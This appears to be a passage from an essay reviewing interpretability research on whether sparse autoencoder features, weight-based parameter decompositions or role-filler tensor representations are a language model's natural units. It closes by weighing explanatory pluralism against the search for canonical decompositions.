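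A natural unit in a sparse model also need not be one in a dense model. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quotation mark after double-quoted text. The translated signal is a direction spread over many coordinates in the dense model, so if it is a natural unit there, that unit is neither a neuron nor an attention head.

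## Whether learned features and weight components are better units

If a language model's units are directions spread over many coordinates, researchers have to find those directions before they can use them in an explanation. The most common approach learns them from the model's activations. A newer one divides up the weights instead, because activations are only the results of the computation that the weights perform.

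### What a sparse autoencoder learns

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to copy a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ makes most entries of $f(x)$ zero and the rest positive. Each entry $f_i$ has its own direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The copy $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry, plus a fixed offset. A feature is one entry together with its direction. Training minimises

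$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the copying error. The penalty $S$ grows as more features become active or as their activations increase, and researchers choose $\lambda$ to set the penalty's weight. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

This objective does not depend on what the model does with $x$, so a feature is at first only a pattern that helps to reconstruct activations from a few active features. Researchers label it by reading texts on which it is active, and test it by intervening. To change feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, they add $(f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$ to the model's activation and let the later layers run as usual. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. The test shows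 that the direction has a specific effect on the output, which one could not say of a random direction, but it does not show that the model normally computes with that direction as a single unit.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is complete (it leaves nothing out), atomic (its units have no smaller parts) and unique (no other set is equally good). Some researchers had hoped that an SAE with a large enough dictionary would find such a set.

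*Feature splitting* is one reason to doubt that learned features are better units. In a small dictionary, a single feature may be active on all text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. Researchers at Anthropic found that a larger dictionary had three features in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. If larger dictionaries only split features in this way, they would describe the same things in more detail.

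Leask and colleagues moved features between SAEs of different sizes to find out what larger dictionaries add. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Google's Gemma 2 model. If adding a feature to a smaller SAE reduced the reconstruction error, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it increased the error, the feature duplicated information already in the smaller SAE.

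Both things happened, and the angle between directions was a fairly good guide to which. This angle can be measured by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2 small, features whose similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Smaller dictionaries therefore leave out some information altogether.

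Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller one, which is roughly the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that stores three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, so only one feature is active at a time.

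The penalty favours the larger dictionary, which has nine features. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the network adds them together. The smaller dictionary represents the result with two activations of 1, so the sum of the activations, $S$, is 2. The larger one uses a single activation along the direction halfway between them, so $S$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A "blue square" feature can therefore appear even if the network stores and uses colour and shape separately.

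Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds in GPT-2 small by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This is good evidence that many feature directions are not atomic, but weaker evidence about the model's computation, because a vector can be the sum of three others without any later layer using the three separately. One could test whether later layers do use them separately by removing only the "Germany" part and checking whether the model's answers about Einstein's birthplace change while its answers about his profession stay the same.

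Chanin and colleagues described a further problem, *absorption*, in 2024. An SAE may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". When "lion" appears in the text, the specific feature may be active while the general one stays at zero, although both should apply. As with the blue square, the SAE needs one fewer active feature if the "lion" direction already includes the first letter. Someone who used the general feature to check whether the model had registered an initial L would get the wrong answer for "lion" without any warning.

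### Training the same dictionary twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner whether they compared the directions features read from or the directions they write to, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

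The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of an SAE's features that appeared in none of the others, which was still about 35% with nine SAEs.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and seemed to respond to short strings of characters inside longer words. On average, though, features shared by more of the SAEs were easier to interpret.

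The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAEs. It fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that use ReLU with a penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had reported over 90%. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, partly because longer training tends to make absorption worse but made their SAEs agree more. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a list of the features the model really uses.

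*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) suggests that the disagreement is less damaging than one might infer from these percentages. The study estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of how a text is written. In an artificial dataset with known features, separate runs found the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into different directions.

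The circle in which some models store the days of the week shows how that can happen. In GPT-2, several SAE features together trace it out. Let the circle lie in a plane with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. Four features are enough to copy any point in the plane exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

Rotating all four directions by 45 degrees gives another perfect dictionary, with the same average loss if the points are spread evenly around the circle. Each rotated feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its closest counterpart in the original dictionary, barely enough for Paulo and Belrose to count it as shared. In three dimensions, a suitable rotation of six such features lowers each feature's best match to 0.67, so none would count as shared, even though both dictionaries describe the same space.

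In a case like this, the natural unit is the plane or space, and the directions within it depend on the researcher's choice or the random seed. That position is reasonable, but it justifies treating the unstable features as a unit only when they are grouped together. A circuit diagram that gives each of them its own node and label would still change from one training run to the next.

SAE features are also not always better than units that need no training. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary neurons were just as small as those made of SAE features, though SAE features may still be easier to label.

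### Dividing the weights

*Parameter decomposition* divides a network's weights into pieces and tries to identify which pieces the network needs for each input. Two methods from 2025 recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that cut across neurons, heads and layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete but very small language model, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Most of the paper's main authors work at the company Goodfire.

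VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece takes the dot product of the activation with one direction, $V_c$, and adds that multiple of another direction, $U_c$, to the matrix's output. If the dot product is 3, the piece adds $3U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate functions in superposition. The pieces and the remainder $\Delta$ add up to the original weights, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.

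For each token, a separate network estimates how important each piece is, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. The next step tests those estimates. It multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and the remainder by any number from 0 to 1, to produce altered weights $W'$. A piece with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, whereas one with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, the main losses are

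$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} = D\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W')\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimal}} = \sum_c g_c^{\,p}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}} = \sum_c g_c^{\,p}\,\log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{\text{batch}} g_c^{\,p}\Big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the model's output probabilities change, $p$ is a positive constant, and the sum inside the logarithm runs over all tokens in a training batch. Training draws some of the multipliers $m_c$ at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.

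The minimality loss minimizes the number of pieces the method marks as important. The simplicity loss discourages pieces that combine unrelated functions. One piece that is fully important on eight tokens adds a penalty of $8 \log_2 9$, or about 25.4. If two pieces can replace it, each fully important on only four of those tokens, the total penalty falls to $2 \times 4 \log_2 5$, or about 18.6.

The faithfulness loss limits the feature splitting that this might otherwise encourage. Suppose a weight of 1 gives $y = x$ on every kind of text. A misleading decomposition could have one piece of weight 1 for legal texts, another of weight 1 for recipes, and a third of weight −1, so that they sum to 1. The output is always correct when only the relevant piece is switched on. But also switching on the recipe piece for a legal text gives $y = 2x$, even though a piece that is unimportant there should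 leave the output correct.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and divided its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were ever used, and an average of 205 were needed per token. To check for splitting, they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. They also tested transcoders, SAE-like dictionaries that imitate what an MLP block computes, and found that the number of features used grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

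This is the best evidence so far that a decomposition can reflect something other than the size a researcher picked. It would be stronger if repeated runs found the same pieces, since two runs could each find 7,000 pieces but not the same ones. The number also depends on other choices, such as the weight given to each loss.

In the second attention layer, none of the pieces in the query and key matrices was confined to one attention head. For example, a query piece that responds to forms of "to be" and a key piece that responds to "it" together make the model attend from "is" back to "it", across several heads. They also often link an "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. If the computation is shared between heads, a circuit diagram with one node per head would divide it in the wrong places. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the spread of the weights alone as only weak evidence of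 such sharing, so they also studied what the pieces do.

### Six pieces or 150

The demand for robustness changes the explanation considerably, as a sentence about a princess shows. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of pieces that would produce "her" with everything else switched off, and found six. Four carry something like "female" forward from "princess", and the other two detect the verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

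The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they leave out whatever stops the rest of the network from producing something else. When the researchers let an adversary choose the strengths of the supposedly unimportant pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that accounted for such changes kept 150 pieces, and an adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

The same thing happens in the three-equation model with the backup. We can give each connection its own weight, with every weight equal to 1:

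$$h_1 = a\,x, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b\,x - c\,h_1), \qquad y = d\,h_1 + e\,h_2$$

With $x = 1$, the smallest set of weights that guarantees $y = 1$, whatever values from 0 to 1 the other weights take, is $a$, $c$ and $d$. The weights $a$ and $d$ alone give $y = 1$ when the other three are 0, but if $b$ and $e$ are then restored while $c$ stays at 0, nothing suppresses the backup and $y$ becomes 2. A mechanist who looked only at which parts were active would probably have missed $c$, the connection through which $h_1$ holds the backup at zero.

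So the extra pieces in the larger graph are not necessarily clutter. But 150 pieces for one pronoun is a lot to understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to have understood them all. They also acknowledge that an arrow in their graphs shows how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them.

The decomposition has other weaknesses:

- When only the important pieces are on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its original training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by an SAE of 16 million features. The models are so different that this says little about which method is better.
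- The decomposition resists a brief adversarial search but not a long one. After 20 steps of search, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on the researchers' measure. After 320 steps it differed by 40.2, compared with 67.2 when all the weight matrices are switched off.
- Some pieces still seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation they read is positive or negative.
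- The measure of simplicity is a stand-in. Nobody has a general way to say how simple the computation done by a piece of the weights is.

Complete robustness may be the wrong target, because thousands of inactive pieces each interfere very slightly with the output, and an adversary can add these effects up. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring only as much robustness as the intended use needs, but they have not settled how much that is.

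They also edited a piece to change the model's behaviour. The piece is active at the start of emoticons, and they altered its write direction so that the model would finish them with "o", as in a surprised face. This worked, but a standard method, training a small adjustment to the same matrix, had fewer side effects when fitted to 947 examples. With only ten examples, the trained adjustment had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers had also picked a task for which they knew suitable pieces existed. The result is therefore a modest demonstration of control, although the edit by hand has the advantage that we know what it does.

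### Units made of roles and fillers

All the units so far are parts that a network adds together, which is a problem when order matters. If a model stored "cats chase dogs" as the sum of one vector per word, it would store "dogs chase cats" as the same vector. Adding vectors for "subject" and "object" wouldn't help, because both sentences have a subject and an object.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve this by multiplication. They call the words *fillers* and the positions *roles*, and combine each filler vector $f_i$ with its role vector $r_i$ in a tensor product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. The representation is the sum of these tables, converted to a vector of the right length by a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$:

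$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

For example, let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1), with (1, 0) for the subject role and (0, 1) for the object role. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first table by the subject vector (1, 0) gives back (1, 2), which is "cats". The plain sum of the two words would be (4, 3) either way.

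An SAE could learn one feature for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". For 80 nouns that can fill either position, it would learn 160 features. The role-filler account uses only 80 noun vectors and two role vectors, and it also explains the relations among the 160 directions.

To test the idea on a language model, McCoy and colleagues specify the fillers and roles they expect, fit the vectors so that the formula matches the model's activations, and then replace those activations with the formula's output. The largest experiment used GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on six tasks that included arithmetic, logic, Python code and converting sentences to the passive voice. They replaced the activations for the varying parts of the prompt at every layer. With roles designed for each task, the model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal.

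They then edited single pairs by subtracting the vector for one filler in one role and adding the vector for another. For instance, they took "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and moved "polite" from the object to the subject. The model responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected answer 90% of the time on average.

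Editing the activations at a word was usually enough to change which word was present. To change a word's role, the researchers also had to edit the activations at other words, or accuracy dropped substantially. Sentence structure therefore seems to be spread over several positions, and searching one position at a time could miss it.

The test most relevant to the choice of units used combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. In experiments with lists of letters, for example, they left out every list with C in third place. If each pair of letter and position had its own unrelated direction, the formula could match letters to new positions only by chance, and would be right at most $1/n!$ of the time with $n$ new pairs, or one time in six with three. The formula did much better than that in nearly all the networks and tasks, though not on arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

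This is strong evidence that the directions for different pairs are systematically related. The formula can also fit poorly. Some schemes with far more roles did worse than simpler ones, and a scheme that ignored order failed on small networks whose task depended on it. But the researchers have to supply the roles, and a good fit doesn't mean that the network uses every distinction they supplied. If a network encoded only positions counted from the left, a formula that used positions counted from both ends would still fit perfectly. The prompts all followed fixed patterns, so it is still unclear how much of ordinary text the account covers.

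McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of the activations but don't say how the network builds or reads them. They don't claim that any part of the network computes a tensor product. A mechanist can therefore accept that the activations are organised into roles and fillers and still ask which heads and MLP blocks organise them that way.

### One decomposition or many

In a 2025 survey of open problems, Lee Sharkey and colleagues described the search for units as "carving neural networks at their joints". Sharkey also co-wrote the SAE study with Leask and the parameter decomposition paper with Bushnaq. On this view the two papers fit together, because if features change with dictionary size, they aren't the joints, and researchers should look for a method whose units don't change in that way. Bushnaq and colleagues say that pieces with all the properties they aim for would be strong candidates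 for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, though they add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

Williams and colleagues think the search rests on an unexamined assumption that a network has one true decomposition. In their view, feature splitting looks like a failure only under that assumption. A small dictionary and a large one may describe the network at different levels, just as biologists describe a body in terms of both organs and cells. They endorse *explanatory pluralism*, which holds that understanding a system often takes several models that cut across each other and serve different aims.

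The comparison with levels fits only some of the evidence, because mechanists' levels relate parts to wholes. Digits in base64 are a *kind* of base64 text, and a feature for them isn't obviously a part of whatever detects base64 in general. It would be a part only if the model computed the general property from the specific ones, which researchers could test by intervening. But coarse and fine categories can both be accurate, so the pluralist's main point still holds when a feature simply splits into finer ones.

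The appeal to different levels is harder to extend to the other findings. Smaller dictionaries lacked some features altogether, so they were missing information, not just describing the network more coarsely. A feature for "starts with L, except in *lion*" is no coarser or finer than one for "starts with L". And two dictionaries of the same size that differ only in their random seed can hardly be at different levels. Pluralists can treat the last case as two models that divide up the network differently, with neither finer than the other, but then they need some way to tell harmless variety from error. Williams and colleagues need one too, since they hope philosophy will help to separate real obstacles from artefacts of how researchers describe a network.

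The pluralists' standard of causal understanding, prediction and intervention rules out some decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a separate set of weights for every training text, each chosen to give the right output on that text. It reproduces the model perfectly on the training data but predicts nothing about a new text, so a pluralist can reject it without appealing to natural joints. Similarly, if two accounts of word order fit the same sentences but only one predicts how the model represents a noun in a new position, a pluralist can prefer that one for its predictions.

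Whether the six pieces for "her" are a wrong decomposition depends on what is claimed about them. They are enough to make the model output "her", even when "lady" replaces "princess", and a claim limited to that is correct. But the adversarial test shows that it would be wrong to say the rest of the network doesn't matter for this answer. So pluralists can say when a decomposition is wrong, provided that whoever proposes it states which interventions and inputs it covers. Without such a statement, "useful for a purpose" excludes very little, since almost any set of pieces is useful for something.

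The criteria for usefulness can also conflict. The combined direction in the three-neuron network is a good unit for intervention, although patching it works only through a neuron that is normally inactive. The two sides disagree about whether this direction supports causal understanding, and Williams and colleagues don't say which of their three criteria should take priority. If causal understanding means knowing how the network normally produces its output, then pluralists also accept a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Accepting that standard would be sensible, and several decompositions could still be correct.

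Pluralists can't choose between two dictionaries that make the same predictions about every input and every intervention, such as the two sets of directions for the circle. I doubt this counts against them, because it is hard to see what either dictionary could be wrong about. People looking for natural divisions in the network have a better argument when independent methods keep finding the same boundaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found subspaces that recur from one SAE to another, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of weight components stayed the same when more were available. If those components read from and wrote to the subspaces that recur across SAEs, and did so over several training runs of both methods, convenience would be a poor explanation of the agreement.
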